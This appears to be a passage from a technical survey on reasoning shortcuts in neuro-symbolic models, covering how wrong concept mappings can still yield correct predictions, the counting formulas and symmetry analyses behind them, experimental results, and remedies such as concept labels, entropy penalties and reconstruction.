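The possible mistakes are easier to count if we ignore the images and look only at the concepts. A concept remapping α takes each true concept vector g to the vector α(g) that the model reports. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as a remapping that gives the right final predictions but changes at least one vector. A shortcut is a collapse if it maps distinct vectors to the same one. No renaming can undo a collapse, because we can't tell the merged vectors apart from the model's output.

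Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, proved a formula for the number of remappings that keep every prediction right. Subtracting the identity gives the number of shortcuts:

shortcuts = (number of remappings α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

The formula relies on three assumptions:

- The correct answer depends on the input only through its concepts, and it follows the rule.
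- Each input has exactly one true concept vector.
- The rule gives exactly one answer for each concept vector.

The sum includes only remappings that the extractor can represent, and only deterministic shortcuts, in which the model always outputs the same vector for the same true concepts. A model can also mix remappings, for example by giving two of them a probability of one half each. But in DeepProbLog, every solution with the highest score is a mix of deterministic ones, so if the formula gives zero, there are no shortcuts of any kind.

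(The 2023 formula included the identity, so a task had shortcuts if the total was greater than one. The 2026 survey subtracts the identity but keeps the old threshold, which should now be zero.)

Concept remappings that keep every answer correct are simple to count when the training data include every combination of concepts and the extractor can represent any remapping. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) derive the count in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*. If n concept vectors lead to the same answer, the model can report any of the n for each of them, which gives nⁿ possibilities. If no two vectors may share a report, there are n!. The total in each case is the product of these numbers over all the answers.

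In the driving example, one vector means "go" and three mean "stop", so 1¹ × 3³ = 27 remappings keep every prediction right, and 26 of them are shortcuts. Only six of the 27 are one-to-one, and one of those six just swaps the two names. The other 21 are collapses, which map different vectors to the same one. In a version of the task where the car also needs a green light to go, seven of the eight vectors mean "stop", and the total is 7⁷ = 823,543.

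Some rules leave no shortcuts. If the answer is 2C₁ + C₂ and each concept is 0 or 1, the four concept vectors give four different answers, so only the identity mapping keeps every prediction right. The data therefore determine which label belongs to which concept, unlike in a mixture with a symmetric prior. A rule can fix what concepts mean, but only for the distinctions that affect its answers.

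### The XOR rule in full

XOR ("exclusive or") is a rule for two concepts with values 0 and 1. Its answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The vectors 00 and 11 lead to the answer 0, and 01 and 10 lead to 1. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to remap four vectors. To keep every prediction right, the model must report 00 or 11 whenever the truth is 00 or 11, and 01 or 10 whenever the truth is 01 or 10. Each of the four vectors therefore has two permitted reports, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 remappings:

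| | 01 and 10 unchanged | 01 and 10 exchanged | Both reported as 01 | Both reported as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **00 and 11 unchanged** | identity | swap the two concepts | collapse | collapse |
| **00 and 11 exchanged** | swap the concepts and flip both values | flip both values | collapse | collapse |
| **Both reported as 00** | collapse | collapse | collapse | collapse |
| **Both reported as 11** | collapse | collapse | collapse | collapse |

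Fifteen of the sixteen are shortcuts. Three of these are one-to-one, so a person who discovered which one the model had learned could correct every report. For example, they could undo the flip by reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. These three remappings are symmetries of the rule, and *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts to symmetries of this kind.

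The twelve collapses are worse. One in the third column also reports 00 and 11 as 00, so the first concept is always 0 and the second is 1 exactly when the two true values differ. The extractor's neural network has therefore computed the final answer by itself and output it as the second concept. The rule layer then combines it with a constant 0, which changes nothing, so the model only appears to reason from two concepts to an answer.

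For XOR, three quarters of the equally good solutions are collapses, which merge different combinations of concept values, so no relabelling algorithm could repair them. With three concepts and an answer of 1 whenever an odd number of them are 1, 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 remappings keep every prediction right, but only 4! × 4! = 576 of these are one-to-one.

### Processing each concept separately

Suppose the two XOR values appear as separate images of a handwritten 0 or 1, and the same network classifies each image on its own. The network can learn only four functions: output the correct digit, flip it, always output 0, or always output 1. If it always outputs the same digit, the two outputs always match, so the final prediction is wrong for 01 and 10. The flip is the only remaining shortcut, and it keeps every prediction right because flipping both digits doesn't change whether they match.

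The swap is no longer possible because the developers have decided which image each concept describes. This outside information fixes which concept is which, but it doesn't fix what each concept's values mean.

The same formula gives more than 10^78 remappings that keep every sum right when a model adds two handwritten digits and reads both at once. But suppose one network reads each digit separately, and let a(d) be the digit it assigns to images of d. Two images of d must add up to 2d, so a(d) + a(d) = 2d. This means that a(d) = d for every digit, which leaves no shortcuts. The same argument fails for XOR because two 0s and two 1s have the same answer.

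The argument also fails if some pairs are missing from the training data. Marconato and colleagues' survey gives an example with two training pairs, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. There are ten ways to divide 9 between two digits and six ways to divide 5, so the network can read the four digits in 60 ways that fit the data. Adding a pair of 5s and a pair with a 5 and a 3 rules out the 59 wrong ones. The pair of 5s determines how the network must read a 5, which determines the 4 and the 3, and the 3 determines the 2.

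In the driving example, separate processing would in principle remove every shortcut. If one network received only the traffic light and another received only the pedestrian, the ordinary rule would force both to produce correct outputs. But both appear in the same image, so someone would first have to mark where each one is, which requires already knowing which is which.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of test tasks, rsbench, and a program, *countrss*, that estimates the risk before anyone trains a model. The program turns the conditions on a remapping into a logical formula and counts the formula's solutions. It assumes some separation between concepts, so its totals are much lower than those for an unrestricted extractor.

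When the training data include every combination of three concepts, it counts 24 solutions for XOR and 6 for AND, which is 1 only if all three concepts are 1. These totals probably include the identity, since the three concepts can be ordered in six ways without changing the result of AND. With a single training example, the count rises to 192 for XOR. For AND, it rises to 48 if the example's answer is 1 and 336 if it is 0, because seven of the eight concept vectors give an answer of 0.

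### How often trained models learn shortcuts

A large number of possible shortcuts does not prove that training will find one. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested this with three systems. Besides DeepProbLog, they used the semantic loss, which penalises concepts that conflict with the rule and the correct answer, and Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth. For each system and task, they trained models from different random starting points until they had 30 that fitted the data almost perfectly. The training data included every combination of concepts. The table shows the share of models that had learned a shortcut:

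| System | XOR with three concepts | Adding two handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 100% | 96.7% |
| Semantic loss | 100% | 82.9% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 100% |

With separate processing, the share fell to zero in all six cases. For addition, this is expected from the algebra. It is also consistent with three-concept XOR if one network reads all three concepts, because flipping three values changes whether an odd number of them are 1. The result does not rule out the flip in two-concept XOR, where flipping both values leaves the answer unchanged.

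Separate processing was not enough when Marconato and colleagues limited the training data to 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. A network can then mistake even digits for odd ones and still get the sum right, for example by reading a 4 and an 8 as a 3 and a 9. They measured performance with F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's reports that are right with the share of true cases it finds, up to a maximum of 100%. The three systems scored between 85% and 99% on the sums, but none scored above 0.3% on the digits.

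Later experiments covered more tasks, and the next table gives DeepProbLog's average scores on them, from 0 to 1. The results for even or odd digits, coloured shapes and simulated driving come from rsbench, and the others come from *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025). The collapse score is the share of concept values, or combinations of values, in the data that the model never outputs.

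| Task | Final predictions | Concepts | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Say whether the sum of two digits is odd | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Add two digits, training on a few all-even or all-odd pairs | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Say whether images of coloured shapes follow the same pattern | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Classify scenes of two to four objects by a logical formula | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
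| Choose safe actions in simulated traffic | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |

Other researchers found similar results. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that DeepProbLog's concept score was 4% on the restricted addition task and 25% on the coloured shapes.

A network can have low concept scores because it recognises objects poorly, rather than because it has learned a shortcut. We can rule out poor recognition for the digit tasks, because DeepProbLog recognised the same kind of images almost perfectly when the rule was ordinary addition. Its concept score fell to 0.43 when the rule required only the sum's parity, meaning whether it is odd or even. If the same network reads every digit, it can report any odd digit for an odd one and any even digit for an even one, or swap odd and even throughout, and still predict parity perfectly. This allows 2 × 5⁵ × 5⁵, or about 19.5 million, mappings,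 of which only 28,800 are one-to-one.

In the 2025 experiments, Bortolotti and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to match the reported concepts to the true ones as well as possible before scoring them. The scores of 0.43 and 0.25 were calculated after this relabelling, so renaming the concepts could not repair these models.

The collapse score can also be low when the concepts are wrong. An extractor that swaps pedestrians and red lights still uses every combination, so its collapse score is zero. On the coloured shapes, Logic Tensor Networks had a collapse score of 0.00 but a concept score of only 0.35.

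### Driving

Marconato and colleagues' 2023 experiments also included real dashcam images from the BDD-OIA data set. The model had to predict whether the car could move forward, stop, turn left or turn right, using 21 concepts. Trained only on the correct actions, DeepProbLog scored 71.4% on the actions and 39.4% on the concepts. For some actions, it produced the same concept vector whatever was in the scene.

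Shortcuts explain only part of the gap between 39.4% and 100%. When Marconato and colleagues trained the extractor on human annotations of the concepts and then applied the rules, it scored only 60.3% on the concepts. Some of the annotations were poor, especially for left turns. A fairer estimate of the loss from training on actions alone is therefore about 21 percentage points. The model trained on annotations scored only 64.8% on the actions, so a developer who compared the two models by their driving decisions would have chosen the one with worse concepts.

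Bortolotti and colleagues tested the emergency rule in rsbench's simulated traffic. They kept the trained extractors and changed the rules so that the vehicle could cross red lights in an emergency. DeepProbLog's score on the actions fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and that of Logic Tensor Networks fell from 0.82 to 0.72. If the concepts had been correct, the change would not have lowered either score. These averages do not show how many of the new errors involved pedestrians, which would matter most to someone deciding whether to use the ambulance.

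### When the model also learns the rule

Many concept-based models learn both the concepts and the rule that turns them into predictions. This leaves more room for error, because a wrong rule can compensate for wrong concepts. When Bortolotti and colleagues let a version of DeepProbLog learn the rule for the parity task, its predictions still scored 0.99, but its concept score fell from 0.43 to 0.07. Its collapse score was 0.80, which corresponds to using only two of the ten digits, enough to record whether each digit is odd or even.

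They then left out of the training data every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. A model could now match every training example by outputting 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, then subtracting the second number from the first. This gives 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one and 0 for two odd or two even digits. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1, which is not a valid answer. A model that learned its own concepts and rule from these data scored 0.99 on the kinds of pairs it had seen and 0.01 on the missing kind.

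## Using a rule's symmetries to predict concept errors, 2026

If a rule permits wrong concepts, a developer will want to know which ones, and whether renaming them would fix them. For the XOR rule, the developer can read both answers from a table of 16 remappings. Most rules have too many remappings to list, but the developer can sort them using the rule's symmetries. Two papers from 2026 develop this idea, and the second also tests it on trained models.

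### Naming concepts as a puzzle

In a constraint satisfaction problem, such as Sudoku, each variable takes a value from a list, and the values together must obey certain constraints. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino treat the naming of concepts as such a problem in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. The variables are the kinds of input a network can tell apart, the values are the names it can give them, and the constraints come from the rule and the training data. All solutions except the intended one are reasoning shortcuts.

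Their first example has four images, showing the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The training data reveal only that the first and last digits add up to 3, and that the middle two do as well. If the network must use each name once, there are eight solutions:

0123, 0213, 1032, 1302, 2031, 2301, 3120, 3210

Each string lists the names the network gives to the four images in order. The first is correct and the other seven are shortcuts.

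He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, had already used such puzzles to determine what a model can learn. They proved that networks that treat all images of one digit alike will learn the right concepts from enough data if the puzzle has a single solution, but not if it has several. When there are several, the long-run error rate on the concepts is at most the share of concepts whose names differ between solutions. Every name differs in the four-image problem, so the upper bound there is 100%.

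The requirement to use each name once can rule out wrong names that the data allow. In another task, the digits run from 0 to 4 and the data contain the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. With the requirement, only the correct names fit. Without it, the network can also read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Both of these are collapses, which trained networks often learn, so a developer can rely on the names being correct only if something in the model enforces the requirement.

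### Symmetries and orbits

An automorphism is a permutation of the values that turns every solution into a solution. In the four-image problem, exchanging the names 0 and 3 turns 0123 into 3120 and 1032 into 1302, and the sums are still right. Exchanging 0 and 1 turns 0123 into 1023, where the first and last digits add up to 4, so this exchange is not an automorphism. The problem has eight automorphisms, including the one that changes nothing.

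A solution's orbit is the set of solutions that the automorphisms can turn it into. Here all eight solutions form one orbit, so every shortcut is the correct assignment with the digits renamed.

Other puzzles have several orbits. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) describes a puzzle with three variables and the values 0, 1 and 2, where the first variable must differ from the second and from the third. It has twelve solutions, and all six permutations of the values are automorphisms. They can turn 012 into 021 or 120, but never into 011, because renaming cannot make two different values equal. The solutions therefore form two orbits of six. If 012 is correct, renaming could repair any other solution in its orbit, but not the solutions in the second orbit, which are collapses.

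### A quick test that fails

If exchanging two names in a rule leaves its constraints satisfied, the rule has a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues show that a rule can also have shortcuts when every such exchange breaks a constraint. Their example uses images of 0, 1 and 2. The second digit must be one more than the first and the third one more than the second, counting from 2 back round to 0, so the solutions are 012, 120 and 201. Exchanging any two names breaks a constraint, but the rule still has two shortcuts, each of which gets every name wrong.

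Labeling any one image is enough to fix this task, because the three solutions disagree about every image. In the four-image problem, one label leaves two solutions, so a second label is needed. (The paper's introduction gives the number left as four, but its worked example gives two.) Takemura and colleagues attribute the two tasks to different mechanisms and describe only the first as having a single orbit, but by their definition both do. The tasks differ because one label removes every symmetry in the first but leaves the second with a symmetry that swaps the two names still in doubt.

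### How hard it is to check and repair a rule

Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a rule is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A question is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check, which here is a single shortcut. "Complete" means that a fast method for this question would give a fast method for every other question in the class, such as whether a logical formula is impossible to satisfy. No method can therefore be fast for every rule unless P = NP.

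The proof turns any formula into a naming task. The intended names always fit, and any other names fit only if they encode a way to satisfy the formula. The task therefore has no shortcuts exactly when the formula can't be satisfied. The number of shortcuts equals the number of ways to satisfy the formula, so counting shortcuts is also hard (#P-complete).

These results concern the worst case, and a particular rule may be easy to check. On eight tasks based on rsbench, a standard solver took about half a second or less, though it stopped after finding 10,000 solutions. Someone designing a task should therefore run a solver before training. If the solver finds a shortcut, the designer knows that the rule allows one. If it runs out of time without finding one, the designer has learned little, so it is better to choose rules that a solver can check completely.

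To repair a task, Takemura and colleagues find a shortcut, pick a concept that is misnamed under it, fix that concept's name, and repeat. This may fix more names than necessary, and they prove that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. If each annotated dashcam image fixes the names of all the concepts it shows, the designer wants the fewest images that together cover every concept. This is set cover, a well-known hard problem. The proof uses a task with no initial constraints and does not require each name to be used once. The difficulty comes entirely from labels coming in overlapping bundles, so the result does not show that choosing labels one at a time is hard.

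The table gives their results for seven of the tasks. The last column shows how many names the repair method fixed when it started from all shortcuts rather than only the one-to-one kind.

| Task | Concepts | All shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts | Names fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Additions with digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Additions of all-even or all-odd pairs | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
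| Coloured shapes (Kandinsky) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| Matching objects (CLE4EVR) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| Dashcam images (BDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| Simulated driving (SDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

The last four tasks used only two to eight invented training examples, and a full data set would rule out more solutions. One or two labels repaired the arithmetic tasks, but the dashcam task needed a label for every concept, so its rule and examples did not help determine which name belonged to which concept.

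The two failures are puzzling. Takemura and colleagues consider the failure on simulated driving consistent with NP-hardness, but the NP-hardness result applies to finding the smallest repair, not to finding any repair. Each step fixes another name, so the method should finish within 21 steps, and they allowed it 100. The cause is more likely in the implementation.

### One renaming for all concepts, or one for each

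Takemura and colleagues define an automorphism as a single permutation that applies to every variable. This suits digits, but not CLE4EVR, where each image shows two objects and the rule depends on whether they have the same colour, shape and material. The version that Xu analyses has two colours, three shapes and two materials, and it would make no sense for a permutation to rename a colour as a shape.

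To apply the definition anyway, Xu numbered the values of each attribute and padded the shorter lists to three. Red and blue became 0 and 1, as did rubber and metal, and the shapes became 0, 1 and 2. Two objects can match in 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 ways. Apart from the permutation that changes nothing, the only permutation of the numbers that works exchanges 0 and 1 everywhere. It turns two red rubber cubes into two blue metal stars, but no permutation that works changes only the colour. The 12 solutions therefore split into six orbits of two. Of the 66 pairs of solutions, 60 are in different orbits, so this analysis leaves 90.91% of pairs unexplained by symmetry.

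Xu instead allows a separate permutation of each concept's values, called componentwise symmetry. Exchanging red and blue for both objects is then an automorphism, and so is any reordering of the shapes or materials. All twelve solutions form one orbit, so 0% of pairs are unexplained. The padded result also depends on the order in which a configuration file lists the shapes. The toroid keeps its name in the original order, and the cube does in reverse order. This difference is meaningless because the rule treats all three shapes alike.

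The criticism is sound, but the 90.91% figure comes from a translation that Xu chose, not from Takemura and colleagues' results. Xu says that a different translation, which tags each value with its attribute, gives a sensible answer. A figure of 0% does not mean that the task is safe, because each correct description still has eleven wrong alternatives, all of which are renamings.

Conversely, a pair can be unexplained even though renaming would fix it. In the driving rule from the previous section, the first value stands for a red light and the second for a pedestrian. The vectors 10, 01 and 11 all mean "stop". Flipping either value throughout, or both, turns one of them into 00, which means "go". The rule's only symmetry therefore leaves every vector unchanged, so every pair is unexplained, including 10 and 01, even though exchanging the names "red light" and "pedestrian" turns one into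 the other. Xu's symmetries permute the values of each concept but never exchange two concepts, so they don't account for the mistake that most resembles label switching.

For concepts with two values, the share of unexplained pairs has an exact formula:

1 − (number of automorphisms − 1) / (number of solutions − 1)

The formula works because flipping values never leaves a solution unchanged, so every orbit has as many members as there are automorphisms. For the driving rule, it gives 1 − 0/2, or 100%. For XOR with the answer 0, where the solutions are 00 and 11, it gives 1 − 1/1, or 0%.

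In BDD-OIA, 812,250 combinations of 20 concepts mean "stop and do not turn". There are only two automorphisms, one that changes nothing and one that flips a concept called "follow", so 99.9999% of pairs are unexplained. "Follow" appears in the program's rules, but other conditions always cancel its effect. A developer could easily overlook this. Xu proves that deciding whether a concept has any effect is coNP-complete in general.

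In the Kandinsky task, the share of unexplained pairs depends heavily on what counts as a renaming. In Xu's version, exactly two of three objects must match in shape and colour. Componentwise symmetry alone leaves 82% of pairs unexplained, but this falls to 45% if the objects may also swap positions.

### Where trained models go wrong

Xu then trained ten small networks to add two handwritten digits and ten to multiply them, using only the sums and products as labels. Xu trained each network on 6,000 random pairs and tested it on 2,000 pairs, 20 for each combination of digits. The networks read both digits correctly about 97% of the time. Xu counted the cases where a network misread a digit but still got the answer right.

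To compare these errors with the theory, Xu found, for each answer, the orbits of the digit pairs that produce it. A product of 12 can come from 2 × 6, 6 × 2, 3 × 4 or 4 × 3, which form one orbit. A product of 0 can come from 19 pairs, which form three orbits: 0 × 0 alone, the nine pairs where only the first digit is 0, and the nine where only the second is. Zero has to keep its name because, in either position, it appears in ten of the pairs and every other digit appears in only one. Of the 49 sums and products that more than one pair can produce, the product of 0 is the only one with more than one orbit.

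All 94 errors occurred when the product was 0, with none in 34,800 tests of the other 48 answers. In 66 of the 94 cases (70%), the model's reading was in the same orbit as the true digits, as when it read 0 and 1 as 0 and 3. In most of the others, it read the non-zero digit as a second 0.

The match has a simpler explanation. When one digit is 0, a model can misread the other as anything and still get the product right. For any other answer, it must misread both digits in a way that leaves the product unchanged. Xu simulated independent errors at each model's own error rates, and 99.9% of the errors that left the answer right occurred when the answer was 0. Having a single orbit also doesn't imply that an answer will have no errors, only that any errors will stay within that orbit.

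The 70% figure is also weak evidence for symmetry, because about 80% of these errors would stay in the same orbit if the networks were equally likely to mistake any digit for any other.

In the best experiment, Xu changed the multiplication table so that 7 took the role of 0, with 7 times anything equal to 7, and trained ten new models. These models made 33 errors of this kind, all when the answer was 7. The errors therefore depend on which value makes the other digit irrelevant, not on the handwritten shape of a 0.

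### Symmetry, architecture and training

Xu distinguishes between what symmetry permits, what the architecture can express and what training selects. In the main experiment, one network read both digits, so it could not rename the first digit's values without renaming the second's in the same way. Allowing only such shared renamings increases the number of answers with more than one orbit from one to 13. A sum of 2, for example, can come from 1 + 1, 0 + 2 or 2 + 0, and a shared renaming cannot turn two equal digits into different ones. But in 12,000 tests, the models made no errors of this kind at the 12 additional answers. The analysis limited to shared renamings was therefore less accurate at predicting where errors would occur, even though it fitted the architecture better.

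Changing the architecture made little difference. When Xu gave each digit its own network, the multiplication models made 101 such errors, again all at 0, and 71% stayed in the same orbit. The addition models made one such error, reading 2 + 7 as 7 + 2.

The training objective helps explain why errors at 0 persist. The probability of a zero product has the same form as the probability of stopping in the driving example. If the first digit has a 0.99 probability of being 0, raising the second digit's probability of being 0 from 0 to 0.9 increases the result only from 0.99 to 0.999. Training on that pair therefore does very little to change how the model reads the second digit. The models averaged 9.4 errors each, about 50% more than the 6.2 predicted by the simulation. Xu suspects that training causes the excess but has not shown it. Supplying the true digits for a quarter of the zero-product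 pairs did not reduce the number of errors, which was 101 compared with 94 without them.

Xu found occasional misreadings that were hidden because the other digit was zero, which makes the product zero either way. These errors are not reasoning shortcuts in the sense of the previous section, because no wrong naming of the digits fits all the multiplication data. As with addition, the answers determine every digit. A shared network must read 1 correctly because 1 × 1 = 1, and then any other digit d because 1 × d = d. Renaming can't repair the misreadings either, even when the wrong digit is in the same orbit as the right one, because renaming 3 as 1 throughout would spoil the many cases where the model reads a 3 correctly.

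CLE4EVR is a better test of naming because its rule leaves the names open. Xu trained 20 models on it, using random vectors with added noise in place of images and telling the models only whether the two objects matched. In 20,223 of 30,000 tests with matching objects, the models gave a wrong description that still satisfied the rule. There is only one orbit, so all of these errors had to be in the same orbit as the truth, and this result checks Xu's software rather than the theory. The padded analysis would have classified 78% to 88% of these errors as unexplained.

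Xu set the noise high to produce many errors, so some of them may be misreadings rather than consistent renamings. But a misreading satisfies the rule only if it affects both objects in the same way, so chance alone is unlikely to have produced wrong descriptions in two thirds of the tests. Nobody has yet shown that orbits predict errors in street scenes, which are much more complex than handwritten digits and random vectors. For CLE4EVR, the rule does not distinguish between the twelve descriptions of a matching pair, so without other information a model could at best treat them as equally likely.

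## Tying concept names to what people mean, 2023 to 2026

When a rule allows several descriptions of the same scene, a developer can give the model more information about what its concepts mean, or have it mark its description as uncertain.

### Labelling the concepts directly

The simplest way to add information is for people to mark the concepts in some of the training images, for example "red light, no pedestrian". Training then minimises

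prediction loss + λ × concept loss

where the concept loss is the sum of −log(the probability the extractor gives to the marked values), and λ sets its weight. An extractor that exchanges pedestrians and red lights still has a perfect prediction loss, but its concept loss is high on any marked image that shows only one of them.

In a mixture that is identifiable up to permutation, k − 1 well-chosen labelled cases can name all k components. Concepts may need far more, because an extractor that reads the whole input at once can treat every combination of concepts as a separate case. Without labels, n concept vectors with the same answer allow nⁿ remappings. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato and colleagues showed that this falls to nⁿ⁻ᵛ once people have labelled examples of v of them, or to (n − v)! if no two vectors may share a report. For three-concept XOR, in which four vectors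 lead to each answer, multiplying the counts for the two answers gives:

| Vectors labelled for each answer | Remappings left | One-to-one remappings left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 36 |
| 2 | 256 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Someone therefore has to label all eight combinations, or six if something else rules out collapses. The 21 concepts in the dashcam data have about 2.1 million combinations, although many cannot occur.

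In the driving example, one labelled image of a red light without a pedestrian reduces the 27 remappings to nine. In three of those nine, the model still classifies a lone pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance would drive on.

These counts describe the worst case. A real network will often carry over what it has learned about red lights from one scene to another, and it must do so if it processes each object separately. If one network reads each digit of an XOR pair separately, a single labelled digit rules out swapping 0 and 1.

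In 2023, Marconato and colleagues found that adding concept labels for the dashcam images raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4% to 60.5%, while its action score fell from 71.4% to 68.2%. Part of the problem was that, in many scenes where the car could turn left, the annotations marked the concepts required by the rules as absent, so no extractor could match both the annotations and the rules.

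Labels also help less when the model learns its own rule for combining concepts. As Marconato and colleagues point out in their survey, such a model can have accurate concepts and still combine them wrongly.

### Adding rules and tasks

Sometimes a developer can remove an ambiguity by stating a commonly known fact, such as that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If the training data include a pedestrian crossing in front of a green light, the extractor can no longer account for the stop by reporting a red light. This method needs no labels, but someone has to notice the ambiguity and know a fact that resolves it. No such fact exists for adding digits, because the rule of addition is already complete.

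Another option is to train the model on a second question about the same concepts. In the earlier example, the two training pairs were 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and one network read each digit separately. The sums alone allow 60 readings of the four digits. Also telling the model whether the first digit in each pair is larger than the second reduces these to 15. Telling it the product instead reduces them to four, because swapping the digits within a pair changes neither the sum nor the product. The survey overlooks these swaps and says that the sum and product leave only the correct reading. Giving the model the sum, the comparison and the product does leave only the correct reading.

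In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained models on three pairs of digits. With sums alone, all three systems scored 0% on the concepts. With products alone they scored between 38% and 78%, and with both at least 98%. Exchanging the digits within a pair was evidently not a problem here, perhaps because some pairs shared a digit, which restricts how the network can read both pairs.

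The developer has to collect a second set of answers, and no general method exists for finding a task that removes the remaining shortcuts. The second task can also have the same symmetry as the first, as multiplication does.

### Prototypes, reconstruction and separate objects

Prototypes reduce the number of labels a developer needs. The developer labels a few examples of each concept and averages the network's internal representations of them. The model then assigns a new input to the concept whose average is closest. According to the survey, Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved in 2025 that one labelled prototype per concept can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling, provided each concept forms its own cluster in the representation. The method resembles using labelled cases to name the components of a mixture, and it fails in the same way if the clusters do not match the concepts. Marconato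 and colleagues list the method as successful on digits and simple shapes but not on dashcam images.

Reconstruction needs no labels. The developer adds a second network that tries to rebuild the input from the reported concepts and from separate variables for details such as handwriting style. If the extractor reports both 2 and 3 as 4, the reported concept doesn't identify which digit to draw, so the reconstruction loss rises. The loss penalises collapses, but an extractor that consistently swaps 2 and 3 still allows perfect reconstruction. Rebuilding a street scene is also much harder than rebuilding a digit.

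Contrastive learning also discourages collapses. It trains the model to give the same concepts to altered copies of one image and different concepts to different images. It is easier to train but has no guarantee, and a careless alteration can change what the image shows.

An entropy penalty requires even fewer resources. It encourages the extractor to use all the values of each concept about equally often across the data. This discourages collapses, but it does not favour the right names, and it can do harm if some values are rare.

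The 2023 experiments tested these remedies on the addition task with only all-even or all-odd pairs. Every model already processed the digits separately. The table shows the concept scores:

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
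| Concept labels | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Reconstruction and labels | 1.9% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Entropy penalty and labels | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| All three | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

No single remedy was enough, and the best combination depended on the system. The counting formulas don't explain why labels alone didn't help DeepProbLog, because they count perfect solutions and the system scored only 85% on the sums. The entropy penalty may have helped partly by getting training out of a poor solution. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the semantic loss did worse because it predicts the answer with an extra neural layer, which gives it more freedom.

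On the dashcam images, the entropy penalty raised DeepProbLog's concept score to 48.1% without any labels, and its action score rose slightly to 72.1%. Using labels as well as the penalty raised the concept score to 61.7%.

A developer can process the objects in a street scene separately by using object-detection software to draw a box around each one, but the software's errors then enter the training data. According to the survey, separate processing is not enough for the coloured-shapes task, where the labels for red and blue can still be swapped.

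### Renaming concepts after training

A developer can also train the model without specifying its concepts and name them later. People annotate a small set of inputs, and the developer counts how often each learned concept occurs with each human one. The Hungarian algorithm then uses these counts to find the best matching, as it does when matching components to labelled cases.

Suppose the developer has 100 images of each kind of scene that requires a stop. The next table is a confusion matrix for two extractors, with a row for each true scene and a column for each report. One extractor swaps the two concepts, and the other reports every hazard as a red light.

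| True scene | Exchange: red light | Exchange: pedestrian | Exchange: both | Collapse: red light | Collapse: pedestrian | Collapse: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the first two columns completely fixes the first extractor. The second extractor puts all 300 images in one column, so renaming that column changes the description of every image at once. Whatever name the developer chooses, 200 of the 300 descriptions will be wrong. With more annotations, the developer could estimate this error more precisely but not reduce it.

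Marconato and colleagues set a stricter condition than avoiding collapse. The extractor must learn the true concepts up to a permutation and a reversible recoding of each one, such as reading every 0 as 1. An extractor could fail this condition without losing any information if it reported a lone red light as "both" and the two together as a lone red light, while identifying lone pedestrians correctly. Renaming or recoding the individual concepts would not fix the error. The developer would have to translate whole combinations, which is easy with two concepts but not with 21. Of the six one-to-one remappings in the driving example, only the correct one and the exchange satisfy the condition.

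Renaming does work for some tasks. The survey describes a game in which an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before reaching a door. The agent may swap the two names, but it must tell the objects apart to finish the task, so a few annotations can correct the names. For tasks where collapse is likely, the survey recommends discouraging it during training with an entropy penalty, contrastive learning or reconstruction, and renaming afterwards.

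### Reporting uncertainty about concepts

Some shortcuts may remain after a developer has tried every practical remedy. The model should then at least have low confidence in the concepts whose meanings training has not determined, but ordinary neuro-symbolic models tend to be very confident about them.

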